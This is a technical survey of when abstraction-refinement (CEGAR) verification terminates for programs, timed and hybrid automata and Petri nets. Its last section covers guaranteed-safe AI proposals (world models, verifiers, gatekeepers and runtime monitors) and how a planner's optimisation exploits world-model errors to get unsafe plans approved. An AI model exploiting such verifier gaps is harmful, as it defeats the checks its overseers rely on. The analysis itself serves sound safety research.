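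Henzinger, Majumdar and Raskin prove a related result in *A Classification of Symbolic Transition Systems*: partition refinement terminates exactly when the quotient is finite. Partition refinement starts from the observable sets and repeatedly computes predecessors, intersections and differences. The tool represents infinite sets by formulas, so it must be able to perform these operations on formulas and recognise when a set is empty.

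One of Henzinger, Majumdar and Raskin's examples is the bakery protocol, in which two processes share a resource. A process that wants the resource takes a number one higher than the other's, and the process with the lower number goes first. The numbers can rise forever, but the protocol's future behavior depends only on what each process is doing (idle, waiting or using the resource), whether each number is zero, and whether the first number is at most the second. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 combinations, which matches the number of classes they report. Only 45 of these can occur, because some contradict themselves, such as those in which the first number is zero but exceeds the second.

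The ticket protocol, on which Yavuz's exact check did not terminate, also has a finite quotient. The refinement method in *Predicate Abstraction with Under-approximation Refinement* verified it in four rounds for two processes and five rounds for three.

The bound on refinements holds only if the quotient is finite over all states, including unreachable ones. This is why refinement diverged earlier on the program that replaces y by y + x until y is negative, even though its only reachable state is x = y = 0. From an unreachable state with x = −1, the program would stop after a number of steps that depends on y, so the full quotient has infinitely many classes. Refinement keeps adding predicates, such as y + 2x ≥ 0, that mark the boundaries between these classes. *Predicate Abstraction with Under-approximation Refinement* notes that ordinary CEGAR with backward refinement diverges on this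 program too. For its own method, it suggests adding predicates that describe the concrete state, here x = 0 and y = 0, when several rounds have failed to settle a transition. With this change, the method terminates whenever the program has finitely many reachable states.

### Clock regions

A timed automaton has finitely many modes and some clocks, which all run at the same speed. A switch between modes can depend on the clocks and can reset them. Suppose there is one clock and the system only ever compares it with 0, 1, 2 and 3. The clock has infinitely many possible values, but they fall into eight regions:

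- the four points 0, 1, 2 and 3
- the three open intervals between them
- everything above 3

The values 2.2 and 2.9 are bisimilar because they satisfy the same tests, a reset takes both to 0, and waiting takes both to 3 and beyond. The clock takes 0.8 seconds to reach 3 from 2.2 and 0.1 seconds from 2.9, but the quotient ignores how long a wait lasts. The values 2 and 2.2 are in different regions because a switch may require the clock to equal 2.

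One example is a machine whose blades need up to two seconds to stop. Its modes are running, stopping, unlocked and unsafe. Pressing the stop button resets the clock, and the lid unlocks once the clock shows at least 3. The machine can go from unlocked to unsafe only while the clock shows less than 2. Each step consists of a wait followed by a change of mode.

A first model that records only the mode has a path from running through stopping and unlocked to unsafe. This path is spurious because the machine can reach the unlocked mode along it only with the clock at 3 or more. The refinement splits the unlocked mode at 2. No transition leads into the part below 2, because unlocking requires the clock to be at least 3 and doesn't reset it, so the next check proves the machine safe. Four modes and eight regions give at most 32 classes, so the loop could have made at most 28 refinements, but it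 needed only one.

With several clocks, the classes must also record which clock will reach its next whole number first. If x is 0.3 and y is 0.6, y reaches 1 before x. For n clocks and comparisons up to K, there are K^n unit cubes and n! orders within each. Five clocks with comparisons up to 10 therefore give at least 12 million regions for every mode.

Refinement can avoid constructing most of these regions. *Automated Predicate Abstraction for Real-Time Models* (2009) describes an earlier method that uses a set of predicates sufficient to separate any two regions. The method discovers which of these predicates it needs from spurious paths.

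A search that ignores the regions can run forever even on a timed automaton. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) gives an example with two clocks, one that is never reset and one that returns to 0 whenever it reaches 1. A forward search never converges, because it finds that the first clock can reach 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. The paper fixes this by letting any clock above all the relevant constants jump to any other value above them. The search then terminates, and the set of reachable modes stays the same.

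### The boundary for hybrid automata

Timed automata are a special case of hybrid automata, whose continuous variables can change at rates other than 1. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues study how general these rates can be before safety becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly for every system. They show that safety is decidable for initialized rectangular automata.

An automaton is rectangular if it treats each variable separately. In each mode, a variable's rate of change lies in a fixed interval. Each test compares a variable with constants, and each reset gives it a value from a fixed interval. For example, the level of a water tank might fall by 2 to 4 cm per second or rise by 1 to 3 cm per second, depending on a valve.

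An automaton is initialized if a variable gets a new value whenever its interval of rates changes. The tank does not satisfy this condition, because turning the valve changes the rate but does not give the water level a new value. A slightly inaccurate clock satisfies it if its rate always lies in the same interval, such as 0.99 to 1.01.

The proof replaces each variable with two bounds, its lowest and highest possible values. If the water level starts at 0 cm and rises by 1 to 3 cm per second, the bounds after two seconds are 2 cm and 6 cm. If the next switch requires a level of at least 4 cm, the lower bound moves up to 4 cm. Each bound changes at a constant rate, so dividing it by that rate turns it into an ordinary clock, and the system becomes a timed automaton.

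This rescaling is why the automaton has to be initialized. An upper bound of 6 cm that has been rising at 3 cm per second corresponds to a clock value of 2. If the rate changed to 2 cm per second and the bound stayed at 6 cm, the clock would have to jump to 3. A timed automaton can only reset its clocks to constants, but here the new value depends on the old one.

The translation preserves the answer to the safety question but does not produce a bisimulation quotient. Henzinger, Majumdar and Raskin cite an initialized rectangular automaton with two variables in which no two states are bisimilar. Initialized rectangular automata always have a finite quotient under trace equivalence, which merges states that allow the same sequences of observations. Trace equivalence is enough for checking safety, but the bound of N − k refinements does not carry over, because splitting off the bad states can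 separate trace-equivalent states.

Relaxing either condition makes safety undecidable:

- If variables can change rate without a reset, a single stopwatch added to a timed automaton is enough. A stopwatch is a clock that the system can pause.
- If the system can compare two variables or copy one into another, a single variable with a constant rate other than 1 is enough. Comparisons between ordinary clocks are harmless.
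- If the rate of one variable can limit the rate of another, three such variables are enough. For example, two variables might each rise at a rate between 1 and 2, with the second always at least as fast as the first.

The proofs simulate a two-counter machine. With a stopwatch, a clock value of 2^(1−n) represents the count n, so lowering the count by one means doubling the clock value. This takes three rounds of four seconds each. If clock c shows x at the start of the first round and returns to 0 when it reaches 4, it does so with x seconds left. The stopwatch restarts from 0 at the same moment, so both show x at the end of the round. In the second round, the stopwatch pauses until c reaches 4 and returns to 0, then runs for the remaining x seconds and ends at 2x. In the third round, c restarts together with the stopwatch, so it also ends at 2x. Every clock stays between 0 and 4, so limiting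 the range of the variables would not make the problem decidable.

### Refinement for rectangular automata

In *Hybrid Automata-based CEGAR for Rectangular Hybrid Systems*, Prabhakar, Duggirala and colleagues (2013) use initialized rectangular automata as abstract models, so checking each model always terminates. They call a CEGAR algorithm complete for a class of systems if it terminates on every system in the class, and semi-complete if it terminates at least on every unsafe one. Their method is complete for initialized rectangular automata and semi-complete for rectangular automata in general. Safety is undecidable for the general class, so no method that gives only correct verdicts can be complete for it.

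For the initialized class, the abstraction merges modes and switches, leaves out variables, and rounds the constants. Refinement can undo these simplifications only finitely many times, because there are finitely many modes, switches and variables, and each new scaling factor used for rounding divides the previous one. The termination argument is based on counting the parts of the system's description, so it does not need a finite bisimulation quotient.

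Rectangular automata that are not initialized need another step. Where a variable keeps its value while its rate changes, the abstract model lets it jump to any value that the switch allows. In one example, x and y both start at −1. In the first mode, x rises at rate 1 and y at a rate between 0 and 1. The system can switch to the second mode while both are between −1 and 0. There x rises at rate 2 and y at rate 3. The system can then enter the unsafe mode only if y is at least 3 while x is at most 1, which is possible only from x = −1, y = 0. The abstract model can jump to that point during the switch, but the original system never reaches it because y cannot overtake x in the first mode.

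The abstract model can jump to this point from anywhere in the square where both variables lie between −1 and 0, so it raises a false alarm. The refinement cuts the square into smaller ones and allows jumps only within each. The dangerous point is about 0.71 away from the nearest point that the system can reach, so squares with sides of 1/3 are small enough to separate them. (The paper uses sides of 1/2, but then one square contains both the dangerous point and the reachable point x = y = −1/2.)

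A suitable grid always exists because the two sets to be separated are closed, bounded and disjoint, and therefore lie a positive distance apart. But in general this distance can shrink towards zero over successive false alarms, and the loop may then keep cutting smaller squares forever.

The guarantee for unsafe systems also requires a different notion of counterexample. A single sequence of modes and switches can have uncountably many runs, so the loop could not check them one at a time. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore treat each sequence as one counterexample and test all its runs together, taking the shortest sequences first.

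Their tool, Hare, combines these methods in a single loop that doesn't exactly match the algorithms in the proofs. They compared it with HyTech, which analyses the full system directly:

| Example | Modes in the system | Modes in the final model | Hare | HyTech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot on a 15 × 15 grid | 225 | 6 | 1.25 s | 0.27 s |
| Two robots on a 14 × 14 grid | 1,962 | 72 | 7.12 s | 346.83 s |
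| Variant of a bouncing ball | 7 | 5 | 0.08 s | did not terminate |

Hare was slower on the single robot, even though its model was much smaller, because it calls HyTech many times to check models and test counterexamples. With two robots, the reductions multiply. In the last example, HyTech's direct analysis did not terminate, but leaving out one of the two variables was enough for a proof.

### Well-structured systems

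A system can also be well-behaved because its states have a suitable order. *Incremental, Inductive Coverability* defines a well-structured system by two conditions:

- Every infinite sequence of states contains a state that is less than or equal to a later one. This rules out infinite strictly descending sequences and infinite sets of states that are all incomparable.
- Larger states can do at least as much as smaller ones. If s has a transition to s′ and t is at least s, then t can reach some state that is at least s′.

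Petri nets are the standard example. A state consists of several counters. Each transition can occur only when the counters have certain minimum values, and it adds or subtracts fixed amounts from them. One state is at least as large as another if each of its counters is at least as large. Unlike two-counter machines, for which safety is undecidable, a Petri net cannot test whether a counter is zero, so raising a counter never blocks a transition.

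The method checks properties for which every state above an unsafe state is also unsafe. It searches backwards from the unsafe states, adding their predecessors in each round. The search must stop, because otherwise each round would add a state that is not above any state found before, and these states would form an infinite sequence that violates the first condition. The sets of states it finds are infinite, but the tool only has to store the finitely many smallest states in each.

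Suppose a computer network has c clean machines and i infected ones. A new clean machine can join at any time, and an infected machine can infect a clean one. The network is unsafe if at least two machines are infected. If a transition requires the counters to be at least g and changes them by d, the smallest state from which it leads to a or higher is max(a − d, g), calculated separately for each counter. Infection requires at least (1, 1) and changes (c, i) by (−1, +1), so the smallest state from which it leads to (0, 2) or higher is (1, 1).

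| Round | New smallest state (c, i) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 2) | two machines are infected |
| 1 | (1, 1) | an infected machine can infect a clean one |
| 2 | (0, 1) | a clean machine can join and become infected |
| 3 | none | the search stops |

The network is therefore safe exactly when it starts with no infected machines, however many clean ones join.

*Incremental, Inductive Coverability* (2013) also gives a refinement algorithm for these systems. It keeps a sequence of sets R0, R1, R2, ..., where Ri contains every state reachable in at most i steps, and possibly more. Each new set begins with all states. If the newest set contains an unsafe state, the algorithm traces it backwards through the earlier sets. If the trace reaches an initial state, the violation is real. If it breaks off, the algorithm removes the state where it broke off and everything above that state. It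 can remove more at once by starting from a smaller state, if the removal is still justified. When two neighbouring sets are equal, they form an inductive invariant and the system is safe.

If the network starts with no infected machines, the false alarm at (0, 2) lets the algorithm remove every state with at least one infected machine from R1, since no machine becomes infected unless another already is. It can do the same for R2, which then equals R1, so the algorithm stops.

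The termination proof again relies on the number of possible refinements being finite. Backward search produces finitely many smallest states, and every removal starts from one of these or from a state below one. In a Petri net, each state has only finitely many states below it, so the algorithm can construct only finitely many different sets. Each set contains the one before it, so two consecutive sets must eventually be equal.

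If a state can have infinitely many states below it, the refinement algorithm may diverge even though backward search terminates. The states in the paper's example are 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus a state ω larger than all of them. The system starts at 0, each number leads to the next, ω leads only to itself, and only ω is unsafe. Backward search stops immediately because only ω leads to ω. The refinement algorithm, however, can remove everything above 1 from R1, everything above 2 from R2, and so on, without ever finding two equal sets.

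## Hybrid systems and the role of a safety margin

Most hybrid systems, in which continuous variables evolve within discrete modes, have neither a finite bisimulation quotient nor a suitable order on their states. Their safety is undecidable in general, so no refinement loop can decide safety for every system. But many well-designed systems have a safety margin, meaning that every run stays at least some positive distance from the unsafe states. The abstract model then only has to be accurate to within that distance, and finitely many refinements can be enough.

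### Refining a model of continuous motion

*Abstraction and Counterexample-Guided Refinement in Model Checking of Hybrid Systems* (Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues, 2003) illustrates the method with a controller that keeps a car out of a canal. The car drives at a constant speed of 2, and x is its signed distance from the middle of the road. The road extends from x = −1 to x = 1, and a border strip on its left separates it from the canal, which begins at x = −2. The car can start anywhere on the road, pointing up to 45 degrees to either side. If it enters the border, the controller steers it back along a circular arc, turning 45 degrees per unit of time. The car returns to the road at the same angle at which it left, so the controller then steers the other way for half as long to straighten it.

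The system has seven modes, such as driving ahead, being on the left border and being in the canal. The first abstract model has one state for each mode, except that the starting mode has two, one for the initial states and one for the rest. Its transitions are the possible switches between modes, regardless of how the car moves.

To test a counterexample, the tool has to work out which states of the next mode the car can reach. An exact answer is possible only for certain classes of systems, so the tool computes a set that contains all the reachable states and possibly others. It has two ways to do this:

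- The coarse method looks for the trajectory that comes closest to the next region. If even this one stays a positive distance away, the transition is impossible. Otherwise, the method counts the whole region as reachable.
- The tight method encloses all the trajectories in polyhedra and intersects these with the next region. This takes much longer.

If the computed set covers only part of the next abstract state, the tool splits that state into the covered part and the rest. If the set is empty, the tool deletes the transition.

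The first counterexample goes from the start to the left border and into the canal. The coarse method cannot rule out the first step, because the car may start at the edge of the road. The tight method then finds which border states the car can enter from the start, and the tool splits these off. The coarse method finds that no trajectory from these states reaches x = −2, so the tool deletes the transition into the canal. Two more counterexamples reach the canal through the right border. After the tool refutes these as well, the model is safe.

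Rough estimates are enough here because the car misses the canal by a margin of about 0.25. If it enters the border at 45 degrees, it follows an arc with a radius of about 2.55 and goes 0.75 past the edge of the road before turning back.

The proof took 185 seconds with the tight method alone and 69 seconds when the tool tried the coarse method first. It took 20 seconds when the tool also tested short fragments of each counterexample before the whole path, because finding one impossible fragment rules out every path that contains it. On a larger model, a cruise control that keeps a car a safe distance from the one ahead, the version with fragments took 43 seconds, while CheckMate, an existing tool for hybrid systems, took 728 seconds.

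### Two new ways to run forever

On a finite system, splitting has to stop when every class contains a single state. A region of continuous states can be split indefinitely, because every piece of positive size still contains infinitely many states. Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues therefore do not guarantee termination, and they note that there may be no finite abstract model that can determine whether the property holds.

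Testing a counterexample can also prevent termination, because the test is only approximate. Platzer and Clarke (2007) show that even a single step of computing where a continuous motion leads is not semidecidable, so no procedure is sure to confirm every true case. An overestimate can make a false alarm look real, as it can on a finite system. A counterexample that passes the test therefore does not prove a violation, although a verdict of "safe" is still reliable.

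Confirming a violation requires a different computation, such as an under-approximation that contains only states the system can reach. A simulation is sometimes enough. Jha's *Numerical Simulation guided Lazy Abstraction Refinement for Nonlinear Hybrid Automata* requires every condition along the simulated path to hold by some margin. If the numerical error is smaller than this margin, a real run follows the same path.

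Roohi, Prabhakar and Viswanathan (2016), in *Hybridization based CEGAR for Hybrid Automata with Affine Dynamics*, use an under-approximation and an over-approximation, each with an error of at most ε. If the under-approximation completes the path, the violation is real. If the over-approximation does not complete it, the counterexample is spurious. Otherwise, the test is repeated with half the error. They prove that this procedure recognises every spurious counterexample. As with the grids for rectangular automata, the two sets to be separated lie a positive distance apart, so a small enough ε separates them.

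The proof does not cover every real violation. If the only violating run just touches the edge of the unsafe region, the over-approximation always reaches the region but the under-approximation may always miss it, in which case the tool would keep halving ε forever.

Roohi and colleagues also prove that each counterexample can come back only finitely many times, but there may be infinitely many different counterexamples, so the loop can still diverge.

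### A number that keeps halving

A system with one variable, x, shows how this happens. It starts at x = 1, each step halves x, and only x = 0 is unsafe. The run goes through 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and never reaches 0.

Suppose the tool divides the range from 0 to 1 into finitely many intervals of positive width. One of them contains 0 and extends up to some positive number w. This whole interval counts as unsafe in the model because it contains an unsafe state. The real run eventually falls below w, so an abstract run enters the unsafe interval. If w is 0.001, this happens at the tenth step, when x is 1/1,024. The test shows that x is not 0, and the refinement cuts the interval somewhere between 0 and 1/1,024. The piece that contains 0 is now narrower, but the run still enters it a few steps later. With a width of 0.000001, the false alarm comes at step 20. The piece containing 0 has positive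 width after every cut, so each refinement is followed by another false alarm.

The predicate x > 0 proves the system safe, because it holds at the start and halving x preserves it. The bisimulation quotient has only two classes, x = 0 and x > 0, but intervals of positive width cannot separate them. As with the earlier programs on which refinement diverged, a short proof exists but the refinements cannot express it.

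Over-approximating the steps can sometimes supply the missing predicate. Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues use Douglas Hofstadter's puzzle about strings of the letters M, I and U, which asks whether a player starting from MI can ever produce MU. The player may add a U after a final I, double everything after the M, replace III by U, or delete UU. Refinement with exact successor sets would never end. But the number of I's starts at 1, and each move doubles it, lowers it by three or leaves it unchanged, so it is never a multiple of three. MU contains no I's, so it is unreachable. An over-approximation that only records how the number of I's changes modulo 3 is enough to prove this after one split.

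### How a margin stops the loop

The halving system causes trouble because its run comes arbitrarily close to the unsafe state. Suppose instead that a system has d variables, each between 0 and 1, so its states fill a unit cube. The distance between two states is the largest difference in any one variable. Suppose also that a step never moves two states further apart, that runs have at most nine steps, and that every real run stays at least 0.1 away from the unsafe states.

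If all the cells have sides of 1/128, the abstract model has no false alarms, because an abstract run stays close to a real run that starts in the same cell. At the start, every state in the cell is within 1/128 of the real one. An abstract transition takes some state of the current cell into the next cell. This state moves no further from the real run during the step, and every other state in the new cell is within 1/128 of where it lands. So each step adds at most 1/128 to the distance. After nine steps, the abstract run is within 10/128, or about 0.078, of the real one. This is less than 0.1, so the last cell cannot contain an unsafe state.

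The calculation also allows an inexact test. The gap between 0.078 and 0.1 is about 0.022, so the tool can overestimate each of the nine steps by up to 0.0024 without causing a false alarm.

The loop can start with the cube as a single cell instead of building the whole grid. For each false alarm, it halves the longest side among the cells on the path. Every false path contains a side longer than 1/128, so the loop only halves sides of at least 1/64, and no side becomes shorter than 1/128. There can thus be at most 128^d cells. Each split adds one cell, so the loop ends after at most 128^d − 1 splits, which is 16,383 for two variables and about 4.4 trillion for six.

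Even with a safety margin, termination depends on which cell the loop halves, because a loop that always halved the smallest cell on the path could leave a wide one in place and run forever.

The bound also depends on how a step changes the distance between two states:

| Effect of one step on distances | Error after nine steps, for cells of width w | Width needed for a margin of 0.1 | Cells, 2 variables | Cells, 6 variables |
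|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves them | less than 2w | 1/32 | 1,024 | about 1.1 billion |
| Never increases them | up to 10w | 1/128 | 16,384 | about 4.4 trillion |
| Can double them | up to 1,023w | 1/16,384 | about 268 million | about 2 × 10^25 |

If every step halves distances, the error stays below 2w for runs of any length, so the limit of nine steps is unnecessary. Refinement still diverges on the system that halves x, because the safety margin is zero. If the unsafe state were x = −0.1 instead, cells of width 1/32 would be enough to prove the system safe for all time.

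### Systems that tolerate small disturbances

The general theorems replace the fixed margin with robustness, which roughly means that a small disturbance of the system does not change the answer. *Analysis of hybrid systems* (Fränzle, 1999) gives a method for systems with linear or polynomial descriptions. The method can fail only if safety depends on the complete absence of noise. If one also ignores low-probability effects of noise, safety becomes fully decidable.

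Damm, Pinto and Ratschan (2005) prove that abstraction refinement terminates for robust non-linear hybrid systems that move in discrete time steps, both when it verifies a property and when it refutes one. *Termination Analysis of Safety Verification for Non-Linear Robust Hybrid Systems* (She, 2011) extends the guarantee for safety proofs to continuous time. The method divides the states into boxes and removes the parts that no run can reach. Whenever the model is not yet safe, it splits a box, which it chooses without using counterexamples. The method terminates if the system is robustly safe, meaning that, for some ε > 0, the system stays safe under every disturbance of size up to ε. The disturbance can affect the motion, the switches between modes, the initial states and the unsafe states.

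Keeping a distance from the unsafe states is not enough to make a system robustly safe. In one of She's examples, x starts at 0 and never changes, and only x = 1 is unsafe, so the run always stays one unit away. But if x drifted upwards at a rate of 0.001, it would reach 1 after 1,000 units of time, and any smaller upward drift would also reach 1 eventually. The system is therefore safe but not robustly safe. Limiting runs to 100 units of time would make it robust, since x could not reach 1 in that time with a drift well below 0.01.

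*Safety verification of non-linear hybrid systems is quasi-decidable* (Ratschan, 2014) gives an algorithm for a very general class of continuous-time systems. "Quasi-decidable" means that the algorithm terminates on every robust problem instance but may run forever on others. Robustness is sufficient for termination but not necessary. For example, the system that halves x is not robust, since a tiny disturbance could take x to 0, but a tool that tries the predicate x > 0 finishes immediately.

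Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) obtain an algorithm that always terminates by changing the question. In their approach, called delta-decidability, the user chooses a positive number δ, and the algorithm gives one of two answers:

- "Safe" means that the exact system has no violation.
- "δ-unsafe" means that there is a violation if every condition in the problem may be off by up to δ.

Both can be true at once, and the algorithm may then give either answer. The result covers functions such as sines, exponentials and solutions of differential equations, but all variables must have bounded ranges, so it applies to runs of limited length.

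Suppose x starts at 1 and halves for nine steps, and δ is 0.0001. The smallest value is 1/512, or about 0.002, and errors of size δ cannot bring it down to 0, so the algorithm must answer "safe". If x halves for 20 steps instead, it falls below 0.000001, which is much less than δ, so "δ-unsafe" is also a correct answer. The algorithm still terminates, but its answer may no longer settle whether the exact system is safe.

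### When nobody knows the margin

To work out in advance how many splits the loop may need, a user has to know the margin. But finding the margin requires working out how close the system can get to an unsafe state, which is at least as hard as checking that it is safe. As with Jhala and McMillan's procedure, a user therefore cannot use the bound to decide when to give up.

The loop halves the longest side on each false path without using the numbers 0.1 or 1/128, which appear only in the proof that the loop ends. The same loop would also end with a margin of 0.001, although the bound for two variables would rise to about 268 million splits.

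Ratschan argues that well-designed hybrid systems are usually robust, so the algorithm terminates in the cases that occur in practice. Damm and colleagues argue the same for safety-critical control applications. This engineering claim is plausible, since real sensors and motors are never exact, but it leaves the size of the margin open. With six variables and a margin of one millionth, the bound from the cube example exceeds 10^43 splits.

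Designers can also set a required margin and treat anything closer as a failure, which is how delta-decidability works. Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues recommend something similar. If a tool with tight estimates cannot refute a spurious counterexample, the real runs probably pass very close to an unsafe state, so it may be better to redesign the system with a larger margin than to look for a more precise proof.

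In *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026) avoid choosing a number for the safety margin by restricting how the claim can be written. Conditions to prove must use strict inequalities such as x > 0, and assumptions must use weak ones such as x ≥ 0. A true strict inequality stays true if the values change slightly, whereas the weak inequality −x² ≥ x² is true only when x is exactly 0. The restriction also rules out controllers that test whether a measurement exactly equals a value v. A controller can instead test whether the measurement lies between v − 0.1 and v + 0.1, which is more realistic.

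Within this language, every true claim that a system can reach some set of states has a proof that a computer can find, even if the system runs for an unlimited time. The theorem does not cover claims that a system avoids a set of states, so it helps to confirm safety violations but does not guarantee that a safe system has a proof of safety. The same was true of programs, where a systematic search finds every violation but may never confirm that there is none.

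### Tools for unlimited and limited runs

Roohi and colleagues built their method into a new version of the tool Hare, which handles affine systems, in which the rates of change depend linearly on the variables. The abstract model divides the states into boxes and replaces the rates in each box with fixed intervals. For example, if x falls at a rate equal to x, then in the model x can fall at any rate from 1 to 2 while it is between 1 and 2. Cutting the box at 1.5 narrows the range of rates to 1 to 1.5 in one half and 1.5 to 2 in the other. The tool refines the model by halving a box, as in the cube example, but only at the point where the counterexample breaks off.

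Hare proved ten of the 14 listed benchmark problems safe, each in less than 30 seconds. One of these had 1,296 modes and took two seconds. Hare ended without a proof on the other four. It uses only over-approximations to test counterexamples, so these four systems may be safe or unsafe. HSolver, which reduces a hybrid system to a finite model without continuous motion, could run on seven of the 14 problems and reached the ten-minute limit on all seven.

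Many tools limit the length of the runs instead. Kundu, Sarkar and Ray (2025), in *A Cegar-centric Bounded Reachability Analysis for Compositional Affine Hybrid Systems*, do this for systems made of several interacting parts. The number of combined modes multiplies with each part, so their tool never constructs the complete system. It works as follows:

1. Find a sequence of mode switches that leads to the unsafe mode within the allowed number of switches, ignoring the continuous motion.
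2. Compute an over-approximation of the states along this sequence, up to a time limit in each mode.
3. If the system cannot complete the sequence or avoids the unsafe states at its end, exclude the sequence and look for another.
4. If the computed states include an unsafe one, stop and report "unknown". If no sequences remain, report "safe".

The tool always terminates in principle, even without a margin, because there are only finitely many sequences of limited length and it never splits a continuous region. If the margin is too small for the precision of step 2, the tool reports "unknown" instead of running forever.

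Kundu and colleagues compared the tool with SpaceEx, which computes reachable sets for affine systems, and with dReach, which applies the idea behind delta-decidability with δ = 0.001. The limits were 20 minutes and 16 GB of memory. These are some of the results for cases with a "safe" verdict:

| System | Combined modes | Switches allowed | New tool | SpaceEx | dReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
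| Three objects on a 3 × 3 grid | 729 | 6 | 0.65 s | timeout | 67 s |
| Five objects on a 3 × 3 grid | 59,049 | 10 | 61 s | timeout | out of memory |
| Two objects on a 25 × 25 grid | 390,625 | 8 | 299 s | timeout | out of memory |
| Reactor with ten control rods | 649,539 | 30 | 6.4 s | 0.1 s | out of memory |

The new tool does best when there are many modes and only a few routes to the unsafe one. It was slower than SpaceEx on an oscillator with 66 variables and only four modes, taking 23 seconds where SpaceEx took three.

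A "safe" verdict from such a tool covers only runs within the limits. On the 25 × 25 grid, an object needs at least 24 switches to cross from one side to the other, so a proof for eight switches doesn't cover most of its possible journeys. Similarly, the variable that drifts upwards at a rate of 0.001 passes every check that stops before 1,000 units of time, and then becomes unsafe.

A limited check can sometimes prove a property for all runs. If one more switch, with no limit on the time spent in each mode, adds no states to those already computed, the computed states form an inductive invariant.

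## How a planner's exploits differ from spurious counterexamples

Every method so far starts from an exact description of the concrete system, such as the text of a program or the equations that govern a car. When an AI system acts in a power grid or a hospital, nobody has such a description of its surroundings. Several proposals would instead check its plans against a world model, which predicts what actions will do in an environment and is often learned from data. If the model turns out to be wrong, someone corrects it and the planning starts again. This resembles CEGAR, but the dangerous error is the opposite of a spurious counterexample, because the model predicts that a plan will work when it would actually fail. Most of the termination theory carries over only if the designers build the model with special care.

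### Proposals to certify plans

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want safety-critical AI systems to come with quantitative guarantees. Their approach has three parts:

- The world model describes how the AI system affects its environment.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not.

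The guarantee therefore holds in the real world only as far as the world model is right. The definition requires the model to cover all relevant future effects and, "if feasible", to over-approximate them. To do this, the model may return a set of probability distributions for an action instead of a single prediction.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator is near the bottom. A model formally verified as a sound abstraction of the laws of physics (an over-approximation, extended to probabilities) is near the top.

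They also consider what to do if the model is wrong. A monitor would look for signs of this while the AI system runs, and a trustworthy backup system would take over if the monitor found any. The backup has to bring things to a safe state, since switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into related work through its Safeguarded AI programme, which started in 2024 and should finish at the end of 2027. The original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), described a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only within agreed safety limits. AI tools would propose corrections to the world model, based on scientific papers, data and conversations with experts. The corrections would go into version control, and people would review each one.

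ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that frontier AI advanced faster than expected, so ARIA stopped the programme's planned strand on specialised machine learning and expanded its work on general tools for modelling and proof. Applications now centre on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects on proving software and hardware secure, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA also dropped a planned second funding round for applications that control physical systems.

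The modelling problem is easier in cybersecurity, because a program's text describes exactly what the program does, provided the hardware works as specified. That condition can fail, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

The wider aim remains. ARIA's *Funded projects* gives the goal of the theory strand as languages that can "soundly over approximate" many application domains. Ammann, in the May 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, describes guarantees "relative to a formal model" and several ways of improving them:

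- People and AI agents revise models, specifications and guarantees as they learn more.
- When a proposed proof fails, the counterexample goes into the next round of the search.
- Monitors check whether new observations are consistent with the model.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes something similar for single agents. Each agent would learn a predictive model together with a symbolic abstraction for verification, and would detect and correct deviations.

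When a proof fails, the counterexample comes from the model, as in CEGAR. A monitor instead raises an alarm in response to events in the world, so the alarm may come too late.

### Two loops with opposite errors

Suppose a warehouse robot can take a corner beside a stairwell either slowly or fast. On a dry floor it always makes the turn, but on a wet floor it falls down the stairs if it goes fast. The world model does not record whether the floor is wet.

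If engineers build this model by existential abstraction, a fast turn in the model can end in the aisle or on the stairs, because each outcome occurs in some concrete state. The verifier therefore rejects all fast turns. On a dry floor this is a false alarm, which the engineers can remove by splitting the state into wet and dry. If refinement ran forever without producing a usable model, the robot would keep taking corners slowly, which would waste time but not put the robot at risk.

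Suppose the robot's model was learned from a month of recordings in which the floor was always dry, so it predicts that a fast turn always ends in the aisle. The planner chooses the fast turn because it saves time, the verifier approves it, and on the first wet day the robot falls down the stairs. The engineers correct the model only after the fall. The plan was an exploit because it was rated safe only due to the model's error.

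| | Refinement loop (CEGAR) | Repair loop |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the model | It allows something that cannot happen | It leaves out something that can happen |
| How the error shows | A violation in the model matches no real run | An approved plan goes wrong |
| Cost of a round | Computing time | Possibly an accident |
| Cost of divergence | No plan gets approval | Accidents may continue without end |

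Knowing that a loop will end after 50 rounds is good news in CEGAR, but in the repair loop those rounds can mean 50 accidents. CEGAR's protection also depends on waiting for the verdict, so a company that deployed the robot after a timeout would lose that protection.

A learned model is usually too cautious in some predictions and overconfident in others. *When World Models Lie* (2026) studies safety filters, which block actions that a world model predicts to be dangerous. Prediction errors can make such a filter too conservative or, more dangerously, overconfident. The repair loop mostly corrects overconfidence, because the planner avoids actions that the model wrongly rates as dangerous and so never collects the evidence that would correct those ratings.

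Planning also makes overconfident errors more likely to matter. Suppose a model rates 999 of 1,000 plans correctly and wrongly gives the remaining one the best rating. A random choice would land on the bad plan one time in a thousand, but a planner that looks for the best-rated plan picks it every time. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes this tendency of optimisation to favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, and adds that errors can build up over a long imagined sequence of actions.

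Removing every exploit is hard. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if there are two policies, or rules for choosing actions, such that one does better in the world and the other does better in the model. If policies may choose actions at random with any probabilities, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the world does, leaving aside trivial cases in which all policies are equally good. The result still holds when only policies close to the best are considered.

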